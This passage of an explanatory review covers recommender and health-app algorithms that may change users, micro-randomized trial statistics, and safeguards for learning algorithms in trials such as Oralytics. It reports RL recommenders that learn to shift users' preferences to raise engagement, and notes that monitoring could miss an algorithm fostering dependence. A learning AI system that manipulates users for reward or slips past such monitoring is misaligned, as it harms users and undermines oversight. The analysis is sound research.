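Most later experiments point the other way. *Exposure to extremely partisan news from the other political side* (2022) reports little evidence of such a backlash among Americans paid to read outlets such as Breitbart or Mother Jones. For *Polarization and Exposure to Cross-Partisan Media in an Electoral Autocracy* (2025), Bowles, Larreguy and colleagues had 4,720 people in Türkiye follow assigned news outlets or none for seven months. Government opponents assigned to pro-government outlets came to like the ruling party 0.19 points more on a five-point scale, while the party's supporters came to like it 0.14 points less after following critical outlets. Bowles and colleagues also cite an American experiment in which regular Fox News viewers who watched CNN for a month became more moderate on the topics it covered,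 though the effect faded within two months.

The simulation's assumption looks doubtful as a general rule, and so does the size of the effect it assumes. Bail and colleagues' bots sent about 700 messages to produce a modest average shift in one party, whereas the simulated recommender sends a concentrated run of opposing articles for seven or eight steps. The two aren't strictly comparable, since the field experiment measured opinions and the simulation changes click probabilities.

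The simulation shows that a standard algorithm, rewarded only for clicks, can discover a plan that gives up clicks for a while in order to change people. It doesn't show how often such a plan is available on real platforms.

If people instead drift towards whatever they read, a recommender gains nothing from the detour. It would send committed partisans articles from their own side whether or not the articles changed them. By Kasirzadeh and Evans' definition, this wouldn't count as exploiting user tampering, even as these users grew more partisan.

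### The same test with deep reinforcement learning

Carroll and colleagues had already tested PPO, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm, in their 2022 paper. Their simulated users drift towards preferences that suit the content they expect to see. Each preference is a point on a circle. Users choose less randomly in some regions of the circle, so a recommender can get more engagement from them there. All users start outside those regions.

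The long-horizon recommender scored 7.49 on engagement over ten-step episodes, compared with 5.71 for a short-sighted one. When the researchers scored the chosen items by the users' original preferences, the long-horizon recommender got −0.08 and the short-sighted one got 1.99. The extra engagement therefore came with content that the users would originally have valued at almost nothing.

The algorithm also found this strategy without experimenting on its users. In another run, the researchers trained it entirely on a predictive model of users, which they had fitted to records of earlier recommendations and choices. With the original simulated users, the resulting recommender scored 6.40 on engagement and −1.24 when judged by the users' initial preferences. A company could therefore train such a policy from its logs before deploying it to any user.

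Carroll and colleagues say they chose a set-up in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to change users, and that this won't happen in every real setting. Their short-sighted recommender moved users in the same direction, though less far.

### Drift without planning

A recommender can change people without planning ahead, just by matching their current tastes. Suppose a feed has only two kinds of article, at −1 and +1 on a political scale, and always sends the one closer to the reader's current position. A reader at 0.1 gets the article at +1. If each article moves the reader a tenth of the remaining distance towards it, they reach 0.19 after one article and pass 0.9 after 21. A reader who starts at −0.1 ends up close to −1.

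*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) simulates this kind of loop and finds that matching content to current opinions pushes users to extremes. Adding variety to the recommendations weakens the effect.

Other models show less drift. Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System and Users' Opinions*, found that many content stances do not change opinions, and that some starting distributions of opinion polarize more easily than others. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), simulated users who always click drift far from their initial opinions, while those who click less when they notice the drift can limit it. Simulations with passive users may therefore exaggerate the problem.

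Retraining creates a similar loop, because a recommender learns from choices that its earlier recommendations shaped. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) simulated two years of shopping by 2,191 Amazon customers, with monthly retraining. As simulated shoppers relied more on recommendations, each one spread their purchases more evenly across products, but for most algorithms total demand became concentrated on fewer products. The effect on how similar shoppers were to each other depended heavily on the algorithm. LightGCN increased similarity by up to 110%, while NeuMF reduced it by up to 33%.

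Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a language model to simulate shoppers in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* About 4,900 simulated customers for office products and 19,400 for toys each chose one of five recommended items per round, for 15 rounds. The language model rewrote each customer's profile every five rounds, and the researchers retrained the recommender after every round. The range of recommended categories narrowed in nearly every comparison. It narrowed more slowly with generative recommenders, which build an item's code piece by piece instead of scoring every item in a list.

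Yang and colleagues deliberately left out reinforcement learning, so none of these recommenders learned to choose items for their effect on a customer's later responses. The narrowing came from prediction and retraining alone. But they measured what customers were shown, which can narrow while tastes stay the same. Their customers also could not leave or refuse all five items.

When language models play the simulated users, the results may depend on incidental design choices, such as how many posts an agent sees or how much it remembers. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) argues that researchers should check whether their conclusions hold when these choices change. Its echo-chamber simulation keeps every agent's opinion fixed, so any clustering comes from who interacts with whom rather than from agents changing their minds.

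## How does a micro-randomized trial measure immediate and lasting effects?

A micro-randomized trial decides at random whether to send each notification. Nobody can observe what a particular person would have done without last night's notification, but over enough of these decisions, the average difference between what people do with and without a notification is the notification's effect.

A micro-randomized trial tested the evening notifications in Drink Less, a British app for people who want to cut down on alcohol. Bell, Garnett and colleagues (2020) described the plan for the trial in *Notifications to Improve Engagement With an Alcohol Reduction App*.

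### The parts of the design

A decision point is a moment when the app may act. Drink Less had one a day, at 8 p.m., for the first 30 days after a user downloaded it. The researchers chose the evening because people with a history of harmful drinking are most vulnerable then, and they limited the app to one decision point a day partly to avoid annoying users.

At each decision point, the software picks from a fixed set of treatment options with known probabilities. Those options determine what the trial can measure. *Reminder Strategies to Improve Meal-Logging Adherence* (Fuchs, Brügger and colleagues, 2026) describes a Swiss trial, still recruiting, that reminds people to photograph their meals. At each decision point the software always sends a reminder, in one of three wordings, so the trial can show which wording works best but not whether reminders work at all.

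The probabilities may depend on a person's history, and a learning algorithm may set them, as long as the software records them and gives every option some chance of being chosen.

A person is available if treating them at that moment would be safe and feasible. In the first HeartSteps trial, which Qian (2025) reanalyzed in *Distal Causal Excursion Effects*, the app did not randomize people who were driving, already walking or offline. These exclusions ruled out about a fifth of the decision points.

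The table compares the three trials, including their proximal and distal outcomes.

| | Drink Less | HeartSteps | Meal logging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision points per person | 30 (8 p.m. daily) | 210 (five a day for six weeks) | 84 (three a day for 28 days) |
| Options and probabilities | No message 0.4, standard message 0.3, new message 0.3 | Activity suggestion 0.6, nothing 0.4 | Three wordings, one third each |
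| Unavailable | Never | Driving, walking or offline | Meal already logged |
| Proximal outcome | Opens the app within an hour | Steps in the next 30 minutes | Logs the meal within two hours |
| Distal outcome | Days until the user drops the app | Lasting habit of activity | More than 75% of meals logged |

An ordinary randomized trial assigns each person once, to one treatment for the whole study. The Drink Less study also did this, assigning 60% of participants to the micro-randomized trial and the rest to either no notifications or the standard message every day at 11 a.m. Comparing these groups can show whether a month of messages keeps people using the app for longer, but it can't separate the effect of one evening's message from the effect of all the messages before it.

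Micro-randomization can separate immediate effects from lasting ones. It also yields many comparisons per person, which helps explain how HeartSteps could work with only 44 adults. But the same random policy applies to all participants, so on its own the design has no group that goes without the app's interventions.

### The causal excursion effect

The quantity these trials usually estimate is the causal excursion effect. Lin and Qian (2026), in *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome*, define it for yes-or-no outcomes such as opening an app. With a single treatment, and an outcome that arrives before the next decision point, their definition becomes

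CEEₜ(s) = log ( E[Yₜ(Āₜ₋₁, 1) | Sₜ = s, Iₜ = 1] / E[Yₜ(Āₜ₋₁, 0) | Sₜ = s, Iₜ = 1] ).

Āₜ₋₁ is the sequence of treatments the person got before decision point t. Yₜ(Āₜ₋₁, 1) is the outcome if the person is treated at t, and Yₜ(Āₜ₋₁, 0) is the outcome if not. Iₜ = 1 means the person is available. Sₜ is any context the researcher wants to hold fixed, such as whether the person used the app yesterday, and can be empty. For quantities such as step counts, researchers take the difference between the two averages instead of the logarithm of their ratio.

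Everyone follows the trial's random policy up to decision point t, then makes one of two brief excursions from it, either with treatment or without. The effect is an average over people, all circumstances not included in Sₜ, and earlier randomly assigned treatments.

Because of that last average, the measured effect depends on the trial. If people tire of messages, a trial that sends many of them will measure a smaller effect for the same message than a trial that sends few. Lin and Qian also point out that the effect is not the difference between always treating people and never treating them.

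When the probability of treatment varies with circumstances, simply comparing treated and untreated moments can give the wrong estimate of the effect. Suppose a walking app sends prompts with probability 0.8 on dry days and 0.2 on wet days, and half the days are dry. Without a prompt, people walk 300 steps in the next half hour on dry days and 100 on wet ones, and a prompt always adds 50. Because most prompts go out on dry days, people average 310 steps after a prompt and 140 without one, which makes the prompt seem to add 170 steps instead of 50.

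Statisticians correct this by giving each moment a weight of one divided by the probability of what the app did. A prompt on a wet day then counts 1/0.2 = 5 times, and a prompt on a dry day 1/0.8 = 1.25 times. Wet and dry days then carry equal weight in both averages, which become 250 steps with prompts and 200 without. The difference is the true 50 steps. Drink Less didn't need these weights for its main analysis, because its probabilities never changed.

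The standard estimator, set out in *Assessing Time-Varying Causal Effect Moderation in Mobile Health* (2016), also centers the treatment. It codes a prompt as 1 and no prompt as 0, then subtracts the probability of a prompt from both. How much people walk without prompts depends on their jobs, the weekday and much else, so any model of it is likely to be wrong. Together, weighting and centering keep errors in that model from biasing the estimated effect of the prompt.

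Researchers let the effect vary by writing it as a short formula. With β₀ + β₁t, for example, where t is time, the effect can rise or fall steadily over the trial. Replacing t with a measure of context lets the effect depend on the person's circumstances. *Assessing Real-Time Moderation for Developing Adaptive Mobile Health Interventions for Medical Interns* (NeCamp, Sen and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial of 1,565 first-year doctors in the United States that let the effect depend on the previous week's mood. Each week for six months, software randomly assigned each doctor to receive notifications about mood, activity or sleep, or to receive none. The notifications improved mood in doctors whose mood had been low the week before, but the estimated effect was negative for those whose mood had been high.

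The trial did not randomize the interns' earlier moods, so this result shows when notifications help but not that mood itself is the reason. Interns in a low mood may differ in other ways, such as having worse shifts.

### What the notifications did

The Drink Less trial covered 349 users and 10,470 randomizations. *How Notifications Affect Engagement With a Behavior Change App* (Bell, Garnett and colleagues, 2023) reports that users opened the app between 8 and 9 p.m. on 12.2% of evenings with a new message, 13.1% of those with the standard message and 3.6% of those with none. After adjustment for users' characteristics and recent use, a notification made opening the app 3.52 times as likely (95% confidence interval 2.91 to 4.25).

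Some of these users would probably have opened the app later anyway. Over the 24 hours after the decision point, the figures were 35.1%, 34.2% and 28.0%, so the gain shrank from about nine percentage points to under seven.

The effect didn't change significantly over the 30 days. The estimated ratio fell by 0.7% a day, with an interval from a 2.5% fall to a 1.2% rise. Compounded over the month, those limits correspond to losing about half the initial ratio or gaining about 40%. The researchers wanted 1,200 users for this question and got fewer than a third of that number. Still, the interval excludes the fall of about 9% a day that they assumed when planning the trial.

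It is unclear whether the messages kept people using the app for longer. Half the users had stopped by day 11 in both groups that got notifications, and by day 7 in the group that got none. Users were counted as having stopped at the start of seven days without use. The difference was not significant (P = .42), but the two comparison groups had only 120 and 97 people instead of the planned 400 each.

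The trial can't show whether anyone drank less. Users left many diary entries blank or filled them in days later, and Bell and colleagues judged the records too noisy to represent drinking over time.

In HeartSteps, the effect of activity suggestions clearly declined over six weeks. Compared with an average of 253 steps in the half hour after a decision point without a suggestion, a suggestion added 167 steps (66%) at the start of the study, but only 35 steps (14%, p = .06) when averaged over the six weeks. Suggestions to take a walk had a larger effect, adding 271 steps at first and 59 overall, but their effect also faded. Suggestions to break up sitting had no detectable effect.

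We would expect the effect to fade if prompts made people less responsive to later prompts, which would be a change in the user state. But the time trend alone doesn't establish this, because enthusiasm for a new gadget or resolution might fade without any prompts.

Chance also decided who got a message the day before, which allows a sharper test of whether one message weakens the effect of the next. In Drink Less, a notification multiplied the chance of opening the app by 3.45 if the user had also got one the previous evening and by 3.65 if not. The first ratio is 5% lower than the second, but the interval runs from 34% lower to 37% higher, so the trial neither detected nor ruled out tiredness after a single message.

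### Effects on later outcomes

Dempsey (2015) listed methods for delayed effects among the field's immediate needs, noting that a suggestion may matter later even if it doesn't get somebody moving in the next hour. One approach is to measure the same outcome several decision points later, which gives a lagged effect. *Assessing Time-Varying Causal Effect Moderation in Mobile Health* already allowed for this.

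Qian's distal causal excursion effect goes further and uses a single outcome from the end of the study. Let D be the trial's random policy and Y the final outcome. The effect of treatment at decision point t is

τ(t) = E[Y(D, but treat at t) − Y(D, but don't treat at t)].

Both versions follow the trial's policy before and after t, and neither treats anyone who is unavailable. If a prompt makes people less available for later prompts, that loss counts against it. The proximal effect would not include this loss because it is measured only when people are available.

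The distal effect also reflects how tired users are of prompts. Suppose each prompt adds 10 steps to a person's daily total at the end of the study, but every pair of prompts at consecutive decision points subtracts 6 steps. A trial that sends prompts with probability p will find an average effect of 10 − 12p steps per prompt, because a prompt can form a pair with the one before it and the one after it. The effect is 7.6 steps if p is 0.2, 2.8 if p is 0.6, and −0.8 if p is 0.9, which makes the same prompt look harmful.

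Qian applied the method to 37 HeartSteps participants, using average daily steps in week six as a rough measure of habit. Sending a suggestion at some point in the first five weeks raised this average by an estimated 69 steps a day (interval from −107 to 245). When Qian let the effect change steadily over time, the estimated effect was 344 steps a day for the first suggestion of the study (−74 to 761) and changed by −3.4 steps with each later decision point (−7.5 to 0.7).

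Qian concludes that early suggestions may matter most for forming habits. That is plausible, but all three intervals include zero. The figure of 344 is also hard to believe as the effect of one notification, since it amounts to about 2,400 extra steps over a week that began more than a month later. In a more flexible version of the analysis, the effect rose during the first week, peaked at the end of it and reached zero about a week later.

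The method needs three assumptions. Every option must have some chance of being chosen at every decision point when the person is available, and the choice must not depend on anything hidden that also affects the outcome. Randomization guarantees both. The third is that one person's treatment doesn't affect another person's outcome, which is reasonable for a private walking app but fails on a social network where users see each other's posts.

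### Effects that need a sequence

Both kinds of excursion effect measure the result of changing a single decision, so they are poor at detecting changes in the user that take several steps. In the earlier nudge example, three nudges in a row permanently raise the chance that a user opens a served item from 0.3 to 0.6. Suppose the app runs a micro-randomized trial, choosing each day between a nudge and a served item with probability 0.5 each.

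On day three, the immediate effect of a nudge is −0.2, because users open nudges less often than served items. The researchers measure the delayed effect by how often users open a served item on day four. The third nudge changes that rate only for the quarter of users who also got nudges on days one and two. On average it raises the open rate by 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075, whereas getting all three nudges raises it by 0.3.

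Detecting an effect a quarter of the size takes roughly 16 times as many participants. Effects that depend on a longer run of nudges are even harder to detect. If it took seven nudges to change a user, the seventh would raise the average open rate by less than 0.005.

Researchers who suspect a run of three nudges matters can look separately at users who were nudged on both previous days, among whom the third nudge has its full effect of 0.3. But they have to know which pattern to look for. With a run of seven, only one user in 64 is in the relevant group, and researchers might try many other patterns first.

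The trial also changes its participants. Over 30 days of random choices, about 91% of users would get three nudges in a row at some point. By day 30 the app would have changed almost everyone, so one more nudge would raise the next day's open rate by only about 0.005, and the estimated effect would approach zero.

A separate group that got only served items would show the change immediately. On day 31, its members would open a served item with probability 0.3, compared with 0.57 in the micro-randomized group. Drink Less had a similar comparison group, which got no notifications, but it was too small to support firm conclusions.

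NeCamp and colleagues tested sequences of notifications by randomizing whole weeks. They expected busy interns to ignore a single notification but perhaps respond to several on one theme, so an intern assigned a week of sleep notifications, for instance, got 3.5 on average. In the nudge example, randomizing blocks of three days would measure the full effect of 0.3. But researchers must guess how long the sequence needs to be, and longer blocks leave fewer randomizations. Each intern in NeCamp's study had 26 in six months.

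### Comparing whole policies

Another approach is to estimate what would happen under a policy that the trial never ran. *Nonparametric Estimation of Optimal Stochastic Just-In-Time Adaptive Interventions for Distal Outcomes* (Wolf, Mitra and Ertefaie, 2026) does this by giving more weight to participants whose treatments happened to resemble what the new policy would have done. The method relies on the same assumptions about randomization and interference as Qian's.

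Weighted estimates lose precision over many decisions because the weights multiply from one decision to the next. Suppose a trial sends prompts with probability 0.5 and researchers want to know what would happen at 0.6. Each prompt a participant got multiplies their weight by 1.2, and each prompt they didn't get multiplies it by 0.8. After 30 decisions, the weights can range from about 0.001 to 237, and by a common rule of thumb the weighted data are about as informative as unweighted data from a third as many participants. After 210 decisions, as in HeartSteps, that fraction falls to about 1 in 3,800.

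Wolf and colleagues stabilize the weights by "tilting", which mixes the policy of interest with the trial's own policy. At decision t out of T, the policy of interest makes up (t/T)^α of the mix, where α is a number the researchers choose from the data. If α is 1 in a 30-day trial with one decision a day, that share is 10% on day 3 and 100% on day 30.

Tilting therefore changes the early decisions most. For a policy like the nudging plan, which differs from ordinary service only in its first three days, tilting would remove most of what the researchers wanted to learn. This is less of a problem in larger trials, where α can be closer to zero. The method also works only for policies that give every option some chance of being chosen, so it could approximate a plan that guarantees three nudges in a row but not test it directly.

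Hybrid designs avoid some of this reweighting by randomizing some treatments often and others rarely. In *Evaluating Time-Varying Treatment Effects in Hybrid SMART-MRT Designs*, Li, Nahum-Shani and Dempsey (2026) analyze M-Bridge, a study of drinking among 591 first-year college students. M-Bridge randomized each student once to start an online program either before the fall semester or during its first month. Every two weeks, it also randomized whether a prompt asking students to report their drinking stressed the benefit to them or to others. When 158 students turned out to be heavy drinkers, the study randomized them again, to either an email listing sources of help or an invitation to chat with an online health coach.

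With both kinds of randomization, researchers can study how the slow and fast parts work together. Li and colleagues define effects that hold one part fixed while the other varies. For example, they ask whether the self-interest prompt works better than the other prompt when the plan is to start early and email heavy drinkers. Grouping students by what they received would not answer this, because only heavy drinkers got the email, and earlier treatments may have affected who drank heavily.

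So far their definitions cover the drinking that students reported every two weeks. They leave effects on end-of-study outcomes to future work because delayed effects complicate the definitions. In the nudge example, a slow randomization between a month of served items and a month of random choices would supply the missing comparison group, while the daily choices would still measure immediate responses.

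Park, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing Understanding of Just-in-Time States for Supporting Physical Activity (Project JustWalk JITAI)*, set out to model each person instead. Over 270 days, their app varied the step goals and walking prompts of 48 inactive adults according to a plan. They aim to fit equations for how each person responds over time, then use them to simulate sequences the person never received, including the diminishing effect of repeated prompts. This could reveal slow changes that single excursions dilute, but predictions for untried sequences would be only as reliable as the equations.

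## How do health trials protect participants from an algorithm that keeps learning?

Health trials protect participants mainly by setting the algorithm's learning rules before anyone enrolls and by limiting what it can do afterwards. In the trial of Drink Less, an app for people who want to cut down on alcohol, the chance of getting a notification never changed, so an ethics board could review the whole policy in advance. When an algorithm updates its policy every week, the board has to approve the trial before the later policies exist.

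Oralytics, an app that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth well, is a thoroughly documented example. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial that ran from September 2023 to July 2024. It enrolled 79 people from dental clinics in Los Angeles, but a software fault spoiled the data of seven, leaving 72 for analysis. Each participant received an electric toothbrush with sensors and took part for 70 days. Twice a day, about an hour before the person usually brushed, the algorithm decided whether to send a prompt. The prompt might be feedback on their brushing or news that they had won a gift for themselves or their favorite charity.

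The algorithm was a contextual bandit that used Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling keeps a range of plausible estimates of how much a prompt helps in a given situation, and sends a prompt with a probability equal to the chance that it helps. For example, if the estimate is 10 seconds of better brushing with a standard deviation of 10, that chance is about 84%. Oralytics used a smoothed version of this rule. Its algorithm used the time of day, the person's recent brushing, how many prompts they had recently received and whether they had opened the app the day before. Every Sunday it refitted a single model to the data from all participants so far.

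### A cost for sending too many prompts

*Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) defines the reward as R = Q − C. Q measures the quality of a brushing session as the number of seconds the person brushed minus the seconds they pressed too hard, capped at 180. The cap means the algorithm earns no extra reward for getting people to brush for too long.

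C is a penalty for sending a prompt to someone who has already had many. It depends on two averages over the last 14 decision points, which cover a week. Ā is the share of those decision points at which the person got a prompt, and B̄ is the person's average brushing quality. Both give more weight to recent decision points, with each one counting 13/14 as much as the one after it.

The thresholds are 111 seconds for B̄, and 0.5 and 0.8 for Ā. The first is the median brushing time in an earlier study, and the research team chose the other two to represent prompts about 50% and 80% of the time. With the weights that the team planned to use in 2022, a prompt has these costs:

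| Recent prompts (Ā) | Recent quality of 111 seconds or less | Recent quality above 111 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 0 | 0 |
| Above 0.5, up to 0.8 | 0 | 100 |
| Above 0.8 | 100 | 200 |

The algorithm is never penalized for not sending a prompt. The first penalty for sending prompts applies sooner for people who already brush well, because the team expected prompts to annoy them sooner.

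Suppose a participant got no prompts at the first seven of the week's 14 decision points and one at each of the last seven. Recent decision points have more weight, so Ā is 0.63 rather than 0.5. If B̄ is 115 seconds, sending another prompt reduces the algorithm's reward by 100. The participant then brushes for 130 seconds, pressing too hard for 10 of them, so Q is 120. The reward is 20 if the algorithm sent a prompt and 120 if it didn't.

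A prompt would therefore have to add more than 100 seconds of good brushing to be worth sending, most of the two minutes dentists recommend. In practice, the algorithm fits a linear model to these rewards, so it learns a smoother version of the penalty than the one in the table.

### Why the cost stands in for the future

In reinforcement learning, the Bellman equation defines the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the situation it leads to. For an algorithm that maximizes brushing quality over time, sending a prompt is the better choice if

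E[Q | prompt] − E[Q | no prompt] > η,

where

η = γ × (E[V(next state) | no prompt] − E[V(next state) | prompt]).

V is the total future reward that the best policy can get from a given state, and γ is the discount factor. The left side of the inequality is the immediate benefit of sending a prompt, and the right side, η, is the later loss from sending it, for example because the person starts to ignore prompts.

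A contextual bandit in effect sets η to zero and sends a prompt whenever the immediate gain is positive. If its reward is Q − C, it sends a prompt only when the immediate gain in Q exceeds C. The cost term C takes the place of η, so the bandit behaves somewhat like an algorithm that plans ahead.

Trella and colleagues chose not to use an algorithm that learns η from data. Each participant had only 140 decision points and brushing varies a lot from day to day, so they didn't expect to have enough data to learn how prompts change people. They also considered bandits more reliable to run without supervision.

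Researchers tested the penalty on simulated users who became less responsive after too many prompts. In three versions of the simulation, each time a user habituated, later prompts lost 20%, half or all of their effect. The algorithm without any penalty did worst in all three.

This result supports using a penalty for prompting if the team is right about when people tire of prompts, but it can't show whether the team is right, because the simulated users habituated under the same conditions that triggered the penalty. When habituation was mild, average brushing was best without the extra penalty for prompting good brushers. The penalty therefore spares people annoyance only to the extent that annoyance would make them brush less well.

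Liao and colleagues' personalized version of HeartSteps also adjusts for delayed effects. It tracks each person's "dosage", a measure of how many suggestions they have recently received. Trella and colleagues point out that this adjustment depends only on past suggestions, while the one in their own algorithm also depends on how well the person has been doing. In HeartSteps, two people with the same dosage would get the same adjustment even if only one of them was already active.

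HeartSteps also adjusts after people tire of its suggestions. *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health*, the protocol for its second trial, describes a Thompson-sampling algorithm that updates every night. If a participant becomes less responsive, the algorithm gives them a break by sending fewer suggestions. If they become more responsive, it sends more.

### The same term with an engagement score

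η is positive when prompts make people less responsive, which makes the algorithm less likely to send them, and negative when an action makes people more responsive, which leads the algorithm to take that action even at an immediate loss. If the target were engagement instead of health, the same formula could lead an algorithm to give up some immediate engagement to make people more responsive, although this is an inference and not a finding from these trials.

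For the app that nudges its users three times, with a discount factor of 0.9, the situation after a third nudge is worth 6 points and the situation after an ordinary item is worth about 4.65. The discounted difference makes η about −1.2. The third nudge loses only 0.2 opens immediately, which is less than the later gain of 1.2, so the app sends it.

η can also be negative when the target is health. A prompt that built a lasting habit of brushing would have future value, and people join the trial hoping for that change. If the target were engagement, the same calculation would favor prompts that build a lasting habit of opening the app, whether or not the user benefits.

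The cost term in Oralytics can never fall below zero, so it can't reward the algorithm for making participants more responsive. An algorithm that learned η from data would not have this limit.

A health app can also have an engagement target. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes MiWaves, an app to help people aged 18 to 25 use less cannabis. In a 30-day trial with 122 participants, its algorithm decided twice a day whether to send a prompt, and its reward was how much the participant engaged with the app and the prompts. Engagement is a reasonable intermediate goal, since people can't benefit from advice they never open. But an algorithm with this reward and a long horizon would earn more reward if participants came to depend on the app, even if they used as much cannabis as before.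 There is no evidence that this happened in MiWaves.

### Safeguards before the trial starts

Ethics review and consent prevent researchers from enrolling people without their knowledge or exposing them to risks that no independent body has assessed. The ethics board of the University of California, Los Angeles, approved the Oralytics protocol and its consent procedures. Participants had to be adults and agree to let researchers automatically collect data on their brushing at home for ten weeks.

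Researchers can also rule out dangerous actions before the algorithm starts learning. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a trial in which an action such as giving a drug could have side effects. The algorithm would then choose only from the actions allowed for the participant's current condition.

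Preregistration means publishing a trial's plan before the trial begins, which makes it harder for researchers to change the treatment or the measure of success after seeing some results. The US National Institutes of Health, which funded Oralytics, requires preregistration for clinical trials, and the plan must cover any algorithm that is part of the treatment.

The research team has to settle the algorithm's design before the trial begins. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions*, explain that changing the algorithm during a registered trial could make the trial's results invalid. The policy still changes as data arrive, but the reward, the information the algorithm uses and the rules for updating the policy stay the same. This prevents a team from increasing the number of prompts halfway through, for example, because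 the results are disappointing.

Running one fixed algorithm throughout a trial also removes one source of hidden incentives, the outer loop that kept copying the most successful learners in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, though researchers still select among designs between trials.

Researchers test candidate algorithms in simulations first because they can't easily correct a bad design later. Trella and colleagues recommend checking both the average result and the 25th percentile, the level that the worst-off quarter of users fall below. Judged by the average alone, an algorithm could look good by helping people who already brush their teeth well while doing little for everyone else.

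Specifying the algorithm in advance doesn't prevent every change. Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues (2025) report in *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* that a bug made the MiWaves algorithm misjudge the time of day. The team corrected it during the trial, gave the corrected algorithm a new version number and recorded the change. Leaving the bug would have kept the algorithm constant but given participants a worse treatment than they had signed up for.

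### Limits while the trial runs

Oralytics keeps the probability of sending a prompt above 0 and below 1. This is mainly to keep the effect of prompts measurable, but it also means that no participant is certain to get a prompt, or certain not to get one, at any decision point. The team's early simulations used a range of 0.1 to 0.9. With those limits, a participant would get between 14 and 126 prompts on average over 140 decision points.

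These limits would do little to stop a short manipulative sequence. If each nudge had a probability of 0.9, an algorithm would still have a 73% chance of sending three in a row on its first attempt.

Limiting the number of messages addresses burden more directly. Oralytics staff checked every day whether any participant was getting too many or too few prompts, and contacted the engineers if so.

The HeartSteps app uses a separate algorithm, which doesn't learn to maximize activity, to send messages that encourage people to get up after sitting for a long time. It aims to send an average of 1.5 of these messages a day. *Evaluation of the HeartSteps Online Sampling Algorithm* (Meng, Dempsey and colleagues, 2025) found that the algorithm met this target on average across 82 participants, but not for every individual, so some people could still get more messages than intended. For every participant,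 the app also sent no such message within an hour of another notification or at times when they had asked not to be disturbed.

Fallback rules prevent a technical failure from leaving participants with no treatment or a nonsensical one. Oralytics had three:

- If the app can't get new instructions, it follows the most recent schedule stored on the phone. The system creates a schedule for the next 70 days every morning.
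- If the system can't create a schedule, it sends each prompt with probability 0.5.
- If some data are missing or corrupted, the algorithm stores them but doesn't learn from them.

The second rule is simple and keeps the data usable, but it ignores how many prompts a person has already had. Sending prompts half the time also keeps Ā close to 0.5, and above that level the reward begins to penalize prompts to good brushers. A coin flip is a reasonable emergency measure for toothbrushing prompts but would be a poor one for a treatment that could do harm.

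### Monitoring and what it caught

The Oralytics team introduced the idea of algorithm fidelity: the algorithm should protect participants and preserve the scientific value of the data. To monitor it, the team sorted possible problems into three levels of severity. Red problems harm participants' experience or the data, for example when someone gets far too many prompts. Yellow problems stop the algorithm from learning or choosing actions properly. Green problems need only a written record, so analysts can account for them later.

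The software emailed engineers about many of these problems, and staff checked a dashboard every day. Trella et al. and Ghosh et al. report several incidents from the two trials.

| Trial | What went wrong | Effect | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oralytics | The algorithm's server went down in November 2023 and January 2024 | 23 people affected the first time, 24 the second | Phones used stored schedules until engineers restarted it |
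| Oralytics | The central server didn't wait long enough to collect everyone's schedule | Some people got blank schedules | Engineers fixed it the next business day |
| MiWaves | Staff removed fraudulent participants, but the algorithm still counted them | One participant got the treatment chosen for another | Engineers fixed it within a day |
| MiWaves | The server ran out of memory | The algorithm crashed | Engineers added memory and an automatic warning |

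Neither trial detected an unreasonable number of prompts or a probability outside the permitted range. This is reassuring about the software, although the Oralytics staff had to check for these problems by hand.

Monitoring also depends on accurate records. In one HeartSteps trial, step counts sometimes arrived too late for the algorithm, which used estimates instead. According to Ghosh and colleagues, the real counts later overwrote those estimates, so researchers could no longer reconstruct why the algorithm had made particular decisions. That would also make it hard to tell whether a learned policy had taken advantage of changes in its users.

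Many clinical trials also have a data and safety monitoring board, a committee that oversees participants' safety and data quality during the trial. A trial may also set stopping rules, which specify in advance what results would end it early. These measures can prevent researchers from continuing a trial after evidence of serious harm appears. Trella and colleagues argue that trials with learning algorithms need real-time monitoring too. An algorithm that updates every week could change everyone's treatment between board meetings.

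### Harms missing from the list

The monitoring system in Oralytics checks for harms that the team listed in advance. Trella and colleagues mention that too many prompts could burden participants, make them ignore later prompts or cause them to drop out, while too few would reduce the health benefit. They also mention that the app could drain the phone's battery or fill its storage, but they don't list a lasting change in what a participant wants, or dependence on the app.

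The early simulations had the same gap. Trella and colleagues assumed that prompts could do harm only by making people less responsive to later prompts. A simulated user could tire of prompts, but the prompts could not directly make that user worse at brushing without them. A real person might come to rely on reminders and stop brushing when they ended, and testing an algorithm only on these simulated users would not show how it handles that.

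Dependence could also be hard to notice during the trial. If people came to brush well only when prompted, the estimated effect of prompts would rise, and the algorithm would appear to be working better. The limits on probabilities ensure that everyone has some occasions without a prompt, so researchers could check whether people brushed worse on those occasions after a week of many prompts than after a week of few. A period without prompts before the trial would also help. HeartSteps recorded at least seven days of activity before it sent any messages.

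The monitoring guidelines are mainly about technical failures. Trella and colleagues count causes such as corrupted data as problems with learning, but explicitly exclude others, such as a bad starting point or a change in how people behave. An algorithm that had learned to raise its reward by making people dependent could be working exactly as coded, so it would trigger an alarm only if it also sent too many prompts or broke some other limit.

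A safety board could look for dependence, but it would need a way to measure it. Stopping rules have the same weakness because only recorded outcomes can trigger them.

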